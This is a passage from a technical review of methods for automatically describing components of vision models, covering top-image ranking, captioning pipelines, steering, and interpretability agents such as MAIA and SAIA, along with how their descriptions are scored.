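Most published work applies this procedure to neurons and sparse autoencoder (SAE) features. Attention heads need extra work in step 1.

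### Turning a response into one number

A neuron or an SAE feature has one activation at each position in an image. Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, follow the usual practice of averaging them:

S(I) = (1/n) · Σⱼ fⱼ(I)

Here fⱼ(I) is the activation at position j of image I, and n is the number of positions.

Averaging a feature's activation over patches favours images in which the feature is active over a large area. Suppose a feature has an activation of 10 on four of the 256 patches in one photo and 0 on the rest, and 0.5 on every patch in another. The averages are 0.16 and 0.5, so the second photo ranks higher even though the first contains the highest activation. Ranking by the maximum would reverse the order, which may suit features for small things such as eyes or road signs.

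An attention head outputs a vector, so the researcher must choose a direction r before there is a number to sort by:

s(I) = ⟨c − c_avg, r⟩

where c is the head's direct contribution for image I and c_avg is its average contribution. Batra, Naghashyar and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control*, use a similar projection to turn a whole layer's activations into one number for an SAE feature.

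Images need to be sorted by projecting the head's output onto a direction, because the output's length can fail to distinguish them. In the toy example for TextSpan, the head's four outputs all have the same length, but projecting them onto "red" separates the red images from the rest.

The direction can come from a TextSpan sentence or from one of SITH's singular vectors. Using a sentence's direction is a way of checking the sentence, because the top images may turn out to share something else. A singular vector doesn't depend on a pool of sentences, and the amount that the head writes along it is

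s(I) = σ · (α₀⟨u, z₀⟩ + α₁⟨u, z₁⟩ + … + α_N⟨u, z_N⟩)

where σ is the singular value, u is the matching reading direction, and αᵢ is the attention that the head gives to token zᵢ. Apart from the class token's term, each term belongs to one patch, so the same calculation provides the map needed in step 4. Each of the head's directions needs its own hypothesis.

### Describe-and-Dissect

Bai, Iyer and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models*, built a pipeline called Describe-and-Dissect from existing models. It crops the most active regions from a neuron's top images, adds the crops to the dataset, and selects the images and crops with the highest average activation. BLIP, an image-captioning model, captions each one, and GPT-3.5 then proposes five short labels that fit most of the captions. One example in the GPT-3.5 prompt pairs captions about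 a red tractor, ottoman, dress, car and spool of cable with the answer "red-themed scenes".

To choose among the five labels, the pipeline has the image generator Stable Diffusion draw ten pictures for each and runs all 50 through the network. Each label gets the score

score = (5 − rank) · E

where rank is the label's place from 1 to 5, based on how strongly its best pictures activate the neuron, and E is the average similarity, measured with CLIP, between those pictures and the neuron's original top images. If a label rests on a coincidence in the original photos, the new pictures should activate the neuron only weakly.

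Bai and colleagues tested their pipeline's labels on neurons from ResNet-50, an older type of image network. Crowd workers rated these labels 4.15 out of 5 on average, against 3.67 for CLIP-Dissect and 3.21 for MILAN. They also chose the pipeline's label as the best of four in 51% of cases. But the workers judged every label against the ten images that most activated the neuron, which favours a method that captions such images. The ratings don't measure whether a label fits the rest of the neuron's activity.

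In a separate test, using generated pictures to choose among labels raised the average rating only from 3.84 to 3.97, so most of the quality comes from the captions and the summary. Generated pictures can also differ from the photographs that the network normally receives. Joseph encountered this problem in 2024 with a feature that seemed to respond to ships. An image generator asked for a ship can produce a cartoon, and a weak response to the cartoon wouldn't show that the label "ship" is wrong.

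Bai and colleagues also replaced the free captions with the best match from a list of 20,000 common English words. In the network's last layer, where each neuron stands for a class, the final labels were almost as close to the class names as those from free captions (sentence similarity of 0.447 against 0.459). But they found single words too limiting for the middle layers. Free captions therefore seem most useful for components that don't correspond to one familiar noun.

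### Which images to rank and show

Ferrando and colleagues show the explainer five images, while MILAN used 15. With very few images, a shared detail may be a coincidence, but vision-language models have difficulty comparing many at once. The hypotheses also improved as Ferrando and colleagues ranked images from a larger dataset, but the gains became small beyond about 15,000 images.

The dataset should also resemble the images the model is used on. Bai and colleagues studied a ResNet-50 that sorts satellite images into ten types of land cover, but the images they ranked also included everyday photographs. Describe-and-Dissect labelled nearly 42% of the neurons in one late layer "fishing". Removing all of those neurons did not change the accuracy for any class. The neurons probably don't fire on satellite images, in which case the label describes a response to photographs that the model was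 never meant to receive.

Top images show only the extreme end of a component's activity. Joseph doubted they were enough to reveal what a neuron does, and suggested captioning images from several levels of activation. For example, if a feature's top five images all show herons, images from the middle of the range could show whether it responds to wading birds in general or to anything long and thin, including reeds.

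Images that look like the top ones but leave the component inactive are even more informative. FALCON, an earlier method that Bai and colleagues discuss, searches for such images. For example, if the feature were inactive on a photo of a reed bed without a heron, that would rule out reeds as the explanation.

For an attention head, the lowest-ranked images are also useful. The number can be strongly negative, so these images show the other end of the head's axis. For the colour head in layer 22 of ViT-L, images from both ends could show whether the axis runs from colourless to colourful, as its TextSpan list suggests. An SAE feature's lowest-ranked images merely lack whatever it responds to, because the feature is zero on most images and has no opposite end.

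### Describing the difference between two sets

Asking what a set of images has in common often produces a true but unhelpful answer. For example, five outdoor photographs of birds share daylight, feathers and a blurred background. Comparing them with another set of images narrows down the possible answers.

Dunlap, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Describing Differences in Image Sets with Natural Language*, developed a method for this called VisDiff. It has two parts, a proposer and a ranker:

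- The proposer draws 20 images at random from each set. BLIP-2, a later version of BLIP, captions them, and GPT-4 compares the captions and suggests ten differences. This happens three times with new samples.
- The ranker checks every suggestion on the full sets. CLIP measures how well each image matches the suggestion, and the ranker calculates the probability that a random image from set A matches better than a random image from set B. A value of 0.5 means that the suggestion doesn't separate the sets at all.

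Dividing the work this way avoids giving thousands of images to one model. *RadDiff* (2026), which adapts the method to radiology, still uses 20 images per set because no existing model can reason reliably over thousands.

Dunlap and colleagues tested VisDiff on pairs of image sets with a known difference. The table shows how often the top suggestion was right for three kinds of proposer, each paired with the same CLIP ranker. GPT-4 graded the suggestions and gave half a point for a partial match.

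| Proposer | Easy pairs | Medium pairs | Hard pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captions compared by GPT-4 | 88% | 75% | 61% |
| All 40 images in one grid, shown to GPT-4V | 95% | 75% | 57% |
| Difference between the sets' average vectors, fed to BLIP-2's language model | 48% | 13% | 12% |

An easy pair of image sets might show dogs and cats in a park, and a hard pair might show salmon sushi and tuna sushi. The grid did better on easy pairs and slightly worse on hard ones, perhaps because pictures lose detail when 40 of them are shrunk to fit in one image. Subtracting vectors worked well only when one set had something the other lacked. For example, "clipart of a dog" minus "a dog" leaves something like "clipart", but "cat" minus "dog" has no obvious meaning.

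The two sets can be somewhat mixed, though mixing lowers accuracy. When Dunlap and colleagues swapped 30% of the images between the sets in the hard pairs, accuracy fell from 63% to 49%. Tolerance for mixed sets matters for model components because their top images usually include a few that don't fit.

VisDiff is easy to adapt to components, although it wasn't designed for them. Set A holds images that activate the component strongly, and set B holds images that activate it weakly. When the component is one of CLIP's own heads, CLIP is also the ranker, so a correct hypothesis can rank too low if CLIP recognises the concept badly, as with CLIP-Dissect. A separate vision-language model that answers "does this image contain X?" would avoid this circularity, but LLaVA-1.5 was less accurate than the CLIP ranker in that role, scoring 38% on the hard pairs.

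A ranked difference is only a hypothesis. When Dunlap and colleagues compared images that two ResNet models misclassified with ones they classified correctly, one of the top suggestions was "people interacting with objects". They checked this with an independent person detector and found that ResNet-50 was right on 67.2% of images with people and 70.0% of images without, so the suggestion held, but the effect was small.

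### Hypotheses for neurons in a monkey's brain

Lad, Franke and colleagues (2026), in *Letting the Neural Code Speak*, applied a similar procedure to macaque neurons. They studied 438 neurons in V1, the first cortical area to process vision, and 205 in V4, a later visual area. Because they couldn't show a monkey a million images, they used a digital twin, a neural network trained to predict each neuron's recorded responses. They ran 1.2 million ImageNet images through it and, for each neuron, selected the 15 images with the strongest predicted response and the 15 with the weakest.

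Gemini 3 Pro then described each chosen image in a long paragraph, detailed enough for someone to redraw the picture. The same model wrote a hypothesis from these captions alone. Lad and colleagues worked from captions because vision-language models tend to focus on what objects are and struggle to compare many pictures, whereas language models are good at finding patterns across texts.

According to the paper's methods section, Gemini looked for features that distinguish the images that activate the neuron most from those that activate it least. But in the results section and the printed prompt, Gemini handles the two groups separately, writing one hypothesis about what excites the neuron and another about what suppresses it. Handling the groups separately loses some of the benefit of contrast, because a detail common to both can appear in both hypotheses.

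The prompt required a concrete description of the visual feature, including its size, position, colour and contrast with the background, and a list of properties that could change without affecting the component's response. Listing these properties makes a hypothesis easier to refute. For example, if the hypothesis is that a neuron responds to dark, round shapes on a pale background regardless of the object, then a plum on a white plate and a tyre in snow should both activate it.

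Lad and colleagues used the lowest-activating images only for neurons that are active at a fairly high level most of the time. If a neuron is normally almost inactive, its activation can't fall much further. The lowest-activating images of an SAE feature provide little information for the same reason.

To test the hypotheses, Gemini wrote 15 prompts for each one, and Imagen 4 generated pictures from them. A search then rotated, slightly shifted and resized the pictures to find the version with the most extreme predicted response. The table shows how many neurons passed a strict threshold, compared with random photographs that went through the same search.

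| Area | Hypothesis | Threshold | Generated images | Random images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V4 | What excites the neuron | Above the 99th percentile | 84.4% | 0.0% |
| V4 | What suppresses the neuron | Below the 1st percentile | 78.9% | 0.0% |
| V1 | What excites the neuron | Above the 99th percentile | 80.6% | 0.7% |
| V1 | What suppresses the neuron | Below the 1st percentile | 47.8% | 4.0% |

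The table counts each neuron's best generated image. If that means the best of 15, the random column is too low for a fair comparison, because at least one of 15 random photos should pass the 99th percentile about 14% of the time. The gap would still be large. More seriously, the digital twin predicted all of these responses, and no monkey saw the new pictures. The V4 twin, the captioner and the image generator also all learned from data that overlaps heavily with ImageNet, so their outputs may be consistent with each other even where a real neuron would respond differently.

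Researchers studying an artificial network can run the new images through the network itself instead of a digital twin, which avoids the twin's errors. They can use the captions and the request for a list of irrelevant properties unchanged. This method produces each hypothesis in a single pass, whereas an agent that runs its own experiments could revise a hypothesis after a failed test.

### Masks and heatmaps

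The explainer needs input that shows which part of each image activates the component. A mask covers the inactive patches, usually with black. A heatmap leaves the whole picture visible and adds a coloured layer over the active patches.

Masks can hide too much of an image. Bai and colleagues give the example of an early ResNet neuron whose cropped regions showed only the colour blue, while the whole images suggested something "aquatic". They treat this as a reason to include whole images. But a neuron in an early layer receives information from only a small part of the picture, so "blue" may well be a better description than "aquatic".

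Lanza, Lee and Wermter (2026), in *Extraction and Analysis of Multimodal Concepts in Vision Language Models*, also argue that black masks remove too much. Each picture in their dataset comes with a question and an answer, which they added to the prompt alongside the masked picture. They scored the results by using CLIP to check whether a feature's images matched its own hypothesis better than nearly all the others. The average success rate rose from 24.6% to 65.8%.

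The gain is smaller than it looks. The new prompt produced 470 visual hypotheses, compared with 1,391 from the old one, and a hypothesis can more easily rank near the top when there are fewer of them. The number of successful hypotheses barely changed, from about 340 to between 310 and 400, depending on whether the count includes another 132 hypotheses that fitted both images and text. The added text seems to have helped mainly by reducing the number of poor hypotheses. It could also steer the explainer towards the subject of the question, even if the feature responds to something else in the picture.

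### When the explainer describes the wrong thing

Leaving the whole picture visible creates a different problem, because the model may describe something outside the highlighted region. Joseph reported in 2024 that when the team showed GPT-4 pictures of frogs with the heatmap over the leaves, it kept answering that the highlighted regions were frogs. When the team masked out the frogs, the model often had too little context to recognise what was left.

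Captioning models learn from captions that name the subject of a photo, so they tend to describe a photo of a frog by naming the frog. ImageNet makes this a bigger problem because it has many animal classes, and the top images for a leaf, bark or grass feature will often have an animal in the middle. The explainer may then name the animal, which fits all the images but isn't what the feature responds to.

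Ferrando and colleagues call this contextual bias and tried to measure it. They compared hypotheses based on top images with hypotheses from a method that doesn't use images of the feature. They selected the 300 features where the two methods differed most on one of their scores, the overlap between the regions that fit a hypothesis and the regions where the feature is active. Google's vision-language model Gemma 3 27B sorted the hypotheses into "background", "animal" and "other". The table shows how many features had a background hypothesis from the image-free method but an animal hypothesis from the top images. Its last column is for a hybrid of the two methods.

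| Vision encoder from | Marking | Top images | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | Masks | 23 (7.7%) | 12 (4.0%) |
| Gemma 3 | Heatmaps | 125 (41.7%) | 116 (38.7%) |
| InternVL3 | Masks | 19 (6.3%) | 13 (4.3%) |
| InternVL3 | Heatmaps | 125 (41.7%) | 117 (39.0%) |

(The paper gives 47.7% for one of the two entries of 125, but 125 out of 300 is 41.7%.)

In both models, heatmaps led to far more animal hypotheses than masks did. The percentages in the table are not error rates for features in general, because the 300 features are the ones on which the methods disagreed most. The image-free method also supplied the "background" labels, so its error count had to be zero.

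### Asking a model to describe a feature directly

The image-free method is steering. It uses the fact that many vision-language models consist of an image encoder connected to a language model, which can describe whatever the encoder passes on. Ferrando and colleagues give the encoder a plain white image and, at one layer, add the feature's direction to the vector at every position:

hⱼ ← hⱼ + α · w

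Here hⱼ is the vector at position j, w is the SAE feature's direction, and α sets the strength. The researchers chose α by trying values on 500 features. They then had the language model complete a sentence that begins "The highlighted element in the image is a". Since the image is blank, anything specific in the answer should come from the feature.

The hybrid applies the same addition while the model processes the feature's top images, which strengthens the feature relative to everything else in the picture. For one feature, the top images alone gave the description "Bird perched on a branch amidst blossoms." Steering alone gave a description of a dense cluster of thin branches with dark berries, and the hybrid gave "Flowering tree branch."

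To compare the methods, Ferrando and colleagues generated pictures from each hypothesis and measured how strongly those pictures activated the feature. The scores below are AUROC values, the probability that a generated picture activates the feature more than a random ImageNet picture does. Chance level is about 0.5.

| Encoder and layer | Marking | Steering | Top images | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
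| Gemma 3, middle | Masks | 0.675 | 0.723 | 0.788 |
| Gemma 3, middle | Heatmaps | 0.675 | 0.791 | 0.838 |
| Gemma 3, later | Masks | 0.773 | 0.782 | 0.810 |
| Gemma 3, later | Heatmaps | 0.773 | 0.857 | 0.908 |
| InternVL3, middle | Masks | 0.655 | 0.768 | 0.823 |
| InternVL3, middle | Heatmaps | 0.655 | 0.775 | 0.833 |

Steering alone scores lowest in every row and the hybrid scores highest. Steering does relatively better on the overlap score, where it ties with masked top images at 0.211 for Gemma 3's middle layer.

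Heatmaps score higher than masks here, even though they produced many more animal hypotheses. One likely reason is that the generated pictures also show the animal's surroundings. An image generator asked for a bird on a flowering branch will draw the branch too, so a feature for branches will respond strongly to a hypothesis about birds. The score therefore doesn't penalise the mistake that steering is supposed to prevent. A fairer test would include pictures that show birds and branches separately.

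### How far to trust steering

Ferrando and colleagues checked that the descriptions depend on the particular feature. On 1,000 features, steering with the feature's own direction scored 0.691, compared with 0.439 for adding random vectors of the same length and 0.448 for using the direction of another, randomly chosen feature.

Descriptions improved as the language model grew from 4 to 12 to 27 billion parameters. However, when given the blank image without steering, the largest model described a stylised bird in flight, while the two smaller models correctly described a white space. A weak feature might therefore get a description that reflects the model's default answer rather than the feature. A bird is an especially bad default when the aim is to avoid descriptions that wrongly mention animals. Running the prompt without steering and discarding descriptions similar to the unsteered answer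 would catch some of these cases.

Top images show what makes a feature respond, while steering shows how the language model describes the feature once it is active. The two can differ, especially because steering adds the same amount of the feature at every position, a pattern no ordinary photograph would produce. Agreement between them is therefore informative, and hypotheses from top images scored higher on the generated pictures when steering had produced a similar description.

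Steering is also practical for checking thousands of features, because it needs one blank image per feature and no ranked dataset. It seems to help with visual properties that captions rarely mention, too. In Gemma 3's encoder, steering led to one feature being described as a blurred background that gives a sense of depth and another as lines converging into the distance.

None of these methods finds a good description for every feature. Even when the researchers picked the best of the three methods for each feature, about 5,000 of the 7,690 features that were ever active in Gemma 3's middle layer had a hypothesis that passed two modest thresholds. Some of the difficulty may lie in the features themselves, since *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) found that people also had more trouble locating and describing features from CLIP, SigLIP and DINO models than features from similar-sized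 models trained on labelled images.

Ferrando and colleagues worked with SAE features in the encoders of Gemma 3 and InternVL3. CLIP has no language model that could answer questions, so trying the method on a CLIP head would require a vision-language model built on the same CLIP encoder. A singular vector from SITH would be the easiest direction to add, because it already lies in the encoder's residual stream. The embedding of a TextSpan sentence lies in the joint space, which in ViT-L has fewer dimensions than the residual stream, so there is no unique way to map it back. Also, a head's direct contribution is to the class token, but many vision-language models use the patch vectors instead. Adding the direction to every patch might still produce a sensible description of the direction, but the images that activate the head would be needed to check that the head uses it that way.

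## Agents that test their own hypotheses

Several hypotheses can fit a component's top-activating images equally well. A researcher can choose between them by making new images, measuring the component's response and revising the hypothesis. An agent, meaning a language model that writes and runs code and acts on the results, can do the same.

*A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024) introduces MAIA, an agent that tests its own hypotheses about vision models. Describe-and-Dissect also tests its labels on generated pictures, but only to choose among five labels it has already written, whereas MAIA can write a new hypothesis when a test fails.

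### How MAIA runs an experiment

MAIA combines GPT-4V, a vision-language model from OpenAI, with a small library of Python functions. A prompt explains the functions and sets a task, such as describing one neuron. GPT-4V writes a short program, the system runs it and returns the numbers and pictures, and GPT-4V updates its list of hypotheses and writes the next program. At the end it gives a description and a short label. The functions let it:

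- measure how strongly the neuron responds to any image, and see which regions caused the response
- fetch the 15 ImageNet validation images that activate the neuron most
- generate images from a text prompt with Stable Diffusion
- edit an image according to a written instruction with InstructPix2Pix
- ask a fresh copy of GPT-4V, which hasn't seen the hypotheses, to describe or summarise images
- save results for later experiments

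MIT CSAIL's *MIT researchers advance automated interpretability in AI models* describes how MAIA investigated one neuron. The neuron's top images showed people in formal clothes and close-ups of their chins and necks. MAIA proposed that the neuron responded to facial expressions, chins or neckties. The images couldn't show which hypothesis was right, because people in formal portraits have all three. MAIA then added a bow tie to an image of a face, and the neuron's response increased. If the edit didn't change the face, neither the expression nor the chin can explain the increase, so the result favours neckties.

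A scarf or a ribbon might have had the same effect, so one edit isn't enough for a final description. Rott Shaham and colleagues give the example of a further test that generates images of a bow tie on a pet and on a child. A strong response to both would mean the description shouldn't mention formally dressed people.

### How well the descriptions predict activations

Rott Shaham and colleagues ran MAIA on 100 neurons from each of three models: a ResNet-152 classifier, DINO, and a CLIP model with the older ResNet-50 image encoder. MILAN, the captioning model from 2022, described the same neurons, and eight interpretability researchers described a quarter of them using MAIA's functions. The researchers typically needed seven rounds of experiments per neuron, and up to 39 for the hardest.

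For each description, GPT-4 wrote seven image prompts that should activate the neuron and seven unrelated ones. The researchers pooled the prompts from all three sources. A second copy of GPT-4 then picked the seven prompts that best fitted each description and the seven that fitted it least, and an image model generated an image from each. If a description is good, the neuron should activate strongly on the first seven images and weakly on the other seven.

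Pooling prompts from different methods penalises incomplete descriptions. If a neuron responds to trains and dogs but its description mentions only trains, GPT-4 may classify another method's dog prompt as unrelated, even though that prompt will strongly activate the neuron.

MAIA's descriptions did better than MILAN's in all three models and were often about as good as the experts'. The table gives the average activations for CLIP, first for the images that should activate the neuron and then for the unrelated images.

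| Part of CLIP's image encoder | Neurons | MILAN | MAIA | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stage 1 (earliest) | 10 | 1.92 / 2.16 | 2.10 / 2.07 | 1.65 / 2.15 |
| Stage 2 | 20 | 2.54 / 2.46 | 2.78 / 2.39 | 2.22 / 2.81 |
| Stage 3 | 30 | 2.24 / 1.70 | 2.27 / 1.70 | 2.41 / 1.96 |
| Stage 4 (latest) | 40 | 3.56 / 1.30 | 4.90 / 1.39 | 4.92 / 1.29 |

MAIA's advantage over MILAN is almost entirely in the last stage. In the first two stages, images matching the experts' descriptions activated the neurons less than unrelated images did. Those neurons may respond to simple patterns that can appear in any picture and are hard to control through an image generator's prompt.

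MAIA's experiments seem to improve its descriptions of CLIP neurons. In a smaller test on the neurons that the experts had also described, images matching MAIA's descriptions produced an average activation of 2.34 when MAIA could only look at top-activating photographs, and 4.34 when it had all its functions and a better image generator, DALL-E 3. Unrelated images averaged 1.90 in both cases.

This evaluation suits MAIA, which develops its descriptions partly on generated images and is then tested on generated images. It also gives higher scores to descriptions of whatever activates a neuron most. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) compared descriptions with activations across the whole range of ImageNet validation images, and MAIA did worse than simpler methods such as CLIP-Dissect.

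### Synthetic neurons with known answers

Nobody knows the correct description of a real neuron, so Rott Shaham and colleagues also built 85 synthetic neurons. Each combines an object detector with a segmentation model, which marks the exact outline of whatever the detector finds. For example, given the text "stripes", the pair returns a mask over any stripes in the image and a number for the detector's confidence, the same kinds of output MAIA gets from a real neuron.

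Some of the synthetic neurons respond to one concept, some to either of two (such as trains or instruments), and some to a concept only when a second one is present (such as a dog with a leash). Crowd workers saw a neuron's true label with two descriptions and chose the description closer to it. They preferred MAIA's descriptions to MILAN's in 73% of comparisons, experts' to MILAN's in 83%, and MAIA's to experts' in 53%.

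The 53% is best read as a tie, because the experts described only about 21 of these neurons. With ten judges for each neuron, chance alone could move the result by about seven points either way. The experts also had the larger lead over MILAN. The published margins of error, all 0.1 points or less, are far too small for a test of this size.

Synthetic neurons are also easier to describe than many real ones, because they are limited to concepts the detector can find from a word or two. Rott Shaham and colleagues note that the detector can't imitate a neuron that detects edges, or one that responds to the pattern of spokes around a hub that flowers and bicycle wheels share.

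### Removing spurious features and finding likely mistakes

Rott Shaham and colleagues tried MAIA on two practical tasks. The first used Spawrious, a dataset of generated pictures of four dog breeds. In the training pictures, each breed usually appears against one kind of background, and the test pictures change the pairings. The researchers trained a ResNet-18 on Spawrious and used ℓ1 regularisation to select the 50 most informative of its 512 final neurons. MAIA then tested whether each of the 50 responded to a single breed regardless of background. It kept 22, and the researchers trained a simple classifier on those.

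| Neurons kept | How they were chosen | Accuracy on the new pairings |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | Original model | 73.1% |
| 50 | ℓ1 regularisation | 77.9% |
| 22 | At random from the 50 | 70.5% |
| 22 | ℓ1 regularisation | 75.7% |
| 23 | MILAN's descriptions of top images | 78.6% |
| 23 | GPT-4V's descriptions of top images | 69.0% |
| 22 | MAIA | 83.7% |
| 22 | ℓ1 regularisation, using balanced data | 86.5% |

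The two GPT-4V results are the most informative comparison because they use the same model, which scored 69.0% when it only described top images and 83.7% when it could run experiments. The result in the last row required pictures in which breed and background were unrelated, which MAIA didn't have.

The task favoured MAIA in other ways. An earlier version of Stable Diffusion had generated the Spawrious pictures, so MAIA's test images probably resembled them unusually closely. The prompt also listed the dataset's five backgrounds, but not which breed appeared with which background. In a real audit, nobody may know which backgrounds to try.

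The second task was to find images that a ResNet-152 classifier was likely to get wrong. MAIA received one of the classifier's outputs, such as the score for "labrador retriever", and looked for kinds of labrador that scored low. It found that the classifier was likely to misclassify black labradors. For some classes, such as flagpoles, it found no weakness of this kind. Rott Shaham and colleagues describe the experiment as exploratory and say it finds only broad categories of failure.

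### What it costs to run

Oikarinen and colleagues ran MAIA for their 2025 comparison, replacing GPT-4V with the cheaper and stronger GPT-4o. Describing 100 neurons cost about $65 for a ResNet-50 and $116 for a ViT-B-16. These totals include reruns for the roughly 10 ResNet neurons and 20 ViT neurons that MAIA did not describe the first time. At $1.16 per neuron, describing the nearly 100,000 MLP neurons in a ViT-L would cost over $110,000.

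They also tried three open vision-language models with 7 to 19 billion parameters. These models failed to write code that ran, lost track of the images when the prompt was long, and accepted only one image at a time. Rott Shaham and colleagues had also found that open models performed much worse than GPT-4V, although their first experiments suggested that further training could help. OpenMAIA, a 2025 workshop project, rebuilt the agent on open-source models.

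### Confirmation bias and faulty images

MAIA sometimes settles on a hypothesis too early. In one case it generated an underwater picture that activated a neuron more strongly than any of the top photographs. It then stopped experimenting and gave a label specific to that picture, although a more general one might have fitted better.

The instructions may encourage this, because the prompt for describing neurons told MAIA to update its hypotheses only when an image produced a higher activation than earlier ones. But a low activation on an image that fits the hypothesis is just as informative. If the neuron with the underwater picture had not activated on a second underwater scene, the label would have been wrong.

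MAIA can ask a fresh copy of GPT-4V to describe the images, which is meant to limit confirmation bias. Rott Shaham and colleagues observed that MAIA did this mostly when earlier hypotheses had failed or the images were complicated. So it may have skipped the check when an early result seemed to confirm its hypothesis.

The image functions also cause errors. InstructPix2Pix sometimes removed the wrong object or changed too much, and Stable Diffusion had trouble with requests such as a flagpole without a flag. If the flag is still there, a strong response can wrongly suggest that the neuron doesn't need one. The researchers reduced these errors by telling MAIA to request replacements rather than removals, such as a plain shirt instead of a bow tie. Better image generators should help, but someone still has to check that each picture shows what the agent requested.

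### An agent that checks its conclusions

*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) introduces SAIA, an agent that looks for the attributes a whole model relies on to recognise something, rather than describing individual neurons. SAIA begins much as MAIA does, but adds a check after it reaches a conclusion. A separate language model writes ten prompts for images that should score high if the conclusion is right and ten for images that should score low. All 20 images contain the object, so any difference in scores should come from the attribute. If the two groups' scores aren't far enough apart, SAIA studies the exceptions and starts again. It can run for up to ten rounds but usually stops after two to four.

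In one example, SAIA first concluded that a model recognised teddy bears better in educational settings. But in the test images, pictures of a child playing with the bear scored highest, whether or not the setting looked educational. SAIA then switched to the hypothesis that the model recognised teddy bears better when a child was playing with them.

Li and colleagues built 130 test models with known weaknesses, such as a bird detector that gives a lower score when the bird isn't on a beach. They measured how often an agent's description correctly predicted a high or low score on new images. SAIA improved over successive rounds and did better than a MAIA-style agent with the same tools and language model. It also did better than the best of ten MAIA-style runs, so the gain doesn't come merely from more attempts.

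This measure gives SAIA an advantage because it is close to the one SAIA uses to check itself. When GPT-4 compared the descriptions with the true answers, it preferred SAIA's in only about 60% of cases. SAIA also did worse on unusual weaknesses, such as an apron detector that favours men. Li and colleagues think the language model's priors about the world may limit which hypotheses it tries.

Ten more test models each relied on two attributes. Five of them required both at once, as in a wooden bench on a beach, and SAIA found both attributes in four of these. In the other five, either attribute was enough, and SAIA found both in only one, probably because it stopped after finding the first. The MAIA-style agent never found both. Missing a second attribute would matter for attention heads, since many may encode several unrelated properties.

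SAIA also examined CLIP, scoring each image by its similarity to a sentence such as "A picture of a scientist". It found that CLIP gave higher scores to images of scientists in traditional laboratories and teachers in classrooms. These differences may not be faults, since people would also find it hard to recognise a teacher on a beach. Li and colleagues leave that judgement to the model's users. A full ten-round run cost about $3.

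### Fewer features and competing hypotheses

One way to make an agent practical to use is to give it fewer things to describe. Stammer, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *AnyBottle*, build image classifiers whose decisions pass through a small set of understandable concepts. They start with thousands of sparse autoencoder features, select the few dozen that a particular task needs, and only then use a MAIA-style agent to name them. They recommend that a person check the names, and point out that a classifier can use even a well-named concept for the wrong reason.

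In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026) use an agent that keeps several hypotheses open about what a language model feature represents. The agent writes 12 texts that should activate the feature and 12 similar ones that shouldn't, scores each hypothesis on seven measures, and revises the weak ones. The first description of one feature mentioned technology and troubleshooting. The revised description added that the text was informal French, which turned out to matter most. If several different hypotheses do equally well, the agent reports them all.

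A revised hypothesis ranked first for 64% to 83% of features, depending on the language model. This is weaker evidence for revision than it seems, because up to four revised hypotheses competed with one original. If all five were equally good, a revised one would rank first 80% of the time.

### Pointing an agent at an attention head

None of these agents has studied an attention head, and no published work appears to have used an agent to do so. The CLIP neurons that MAIA studied came from a ResNet encoder, and SAIA studies CLIP as a whole.

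The main change would be to the function that measures the response, which would return the projection of the head's output onto a chosen direction, along with the matching patch map, instead of a neuron's activation. Oikarinen and colleagues' ViT experiment is a partial precedent because it used only the class token's activations, which also gave one number per image.

MAIA's prompt would also have to change. It covers only what activates a neuron most, so a version for heads would need instructions to describe and test each end of the direction separately. At the ViT price, examining one direction in each of the 64 late heads of ViT-L would cost about $75, and examining all 4,096 directions about $4,750. Testing both ends would add to these costs.

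A head agent would also benefit from a function for intervening on the model, which MAIA lacks. Atkinson and Feucht argue that an explanation should be tested this way as well as by predicting activations. In CLIP, the function could remove a head's direct contribution and return the new similarity scores. For example, the agent could generate images of teachers in classrooms and outdoors, then remove the head that TextSpan describes with parks, homes and subway stations. If the classroom affects the scores through that head, the gap between the two groups' scores should shrink. Removing a colour head should leave the gap nearly unchanged.

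## Scoring how accurate a description is

A description can fit all of a component's top-activating images and still be wrong. It may be too broad and fit many images that don't activate the component, or too narrow and miss some that do. It may also account for the strongest responses but not the weaker ones. Detecting these errors requires testing the description on images from the component's whole range of responses, with a score that drops if the description is too broad or too narrow.

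### An example in counts

Suppose a feature responds to wading birds. In a set of 1,000 images, its activation is 10 on each of 20 heron images, 5 on each of 30 images of other wading birds, and 0 on everything else, including 150 images of other birds. The top 15 images all show herons, so "heron", "wading bird" and "bird" fit them equally well, but the three descriptions get very different scores over the whole set.

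| Description | Images it fits | Fit to top 15 | Recall | Precision | IoU | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Heron" | 20 | 15 of 15 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.85 |
| "Wading bird" | 50 | 15 of 15 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| "Bird" | 200 | 15 of 15 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.43 |

Recall is the share of activating images that the description fits. Precision is the share of images fitting the description that activate the feature. IoU (intersection over union) divides the number of images that do both by the number that do at least one. The last column is Pearson's correlation,

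ρ = average of (aᵢ − ā)(cᵢ − c̄) / (σₐ · σ_c)

where aᵢ is the activation on image i, cᵢ is 1 if the description fits the image and 0 if it doesn't, ā and c̄ are their averages, and σₐ and σ_c are their standard deviations.

"Wading bird" has the same recall as "bird" and the same precision as "heron", but IoU and correlation both rank it first. Correlation penalizes "heron" less than IoU does because the 30 images that "heron" misses activate the feature more weakly. Even "wading bird" has a correlation below 1, because it doesn't capture that herons activate the feature twice as strongly as other wading birds.

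Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, argue that a good description should tell a reader which inputs activate a component strongly and which don't. Their framework covers any component that gives one number per input, which includes the projection of a head's output onto one direction but not a whole attention head. Correlation suits such a projection because it handles negative values. Recall, precision and IoU need a cut-off for "active", so they measure one end of the axis at a time.

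### What the common scores measure

The most common test has been to show people the top images and ask whether the description fits. Oikarinen and colleagues show that this test measures only recall, and only for the strongest responses. In the example, raters would approve all three descriptions. Even a component with no definite function has top images, and *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) says that methods based on highly activating images ignore the possibility that such components exist.

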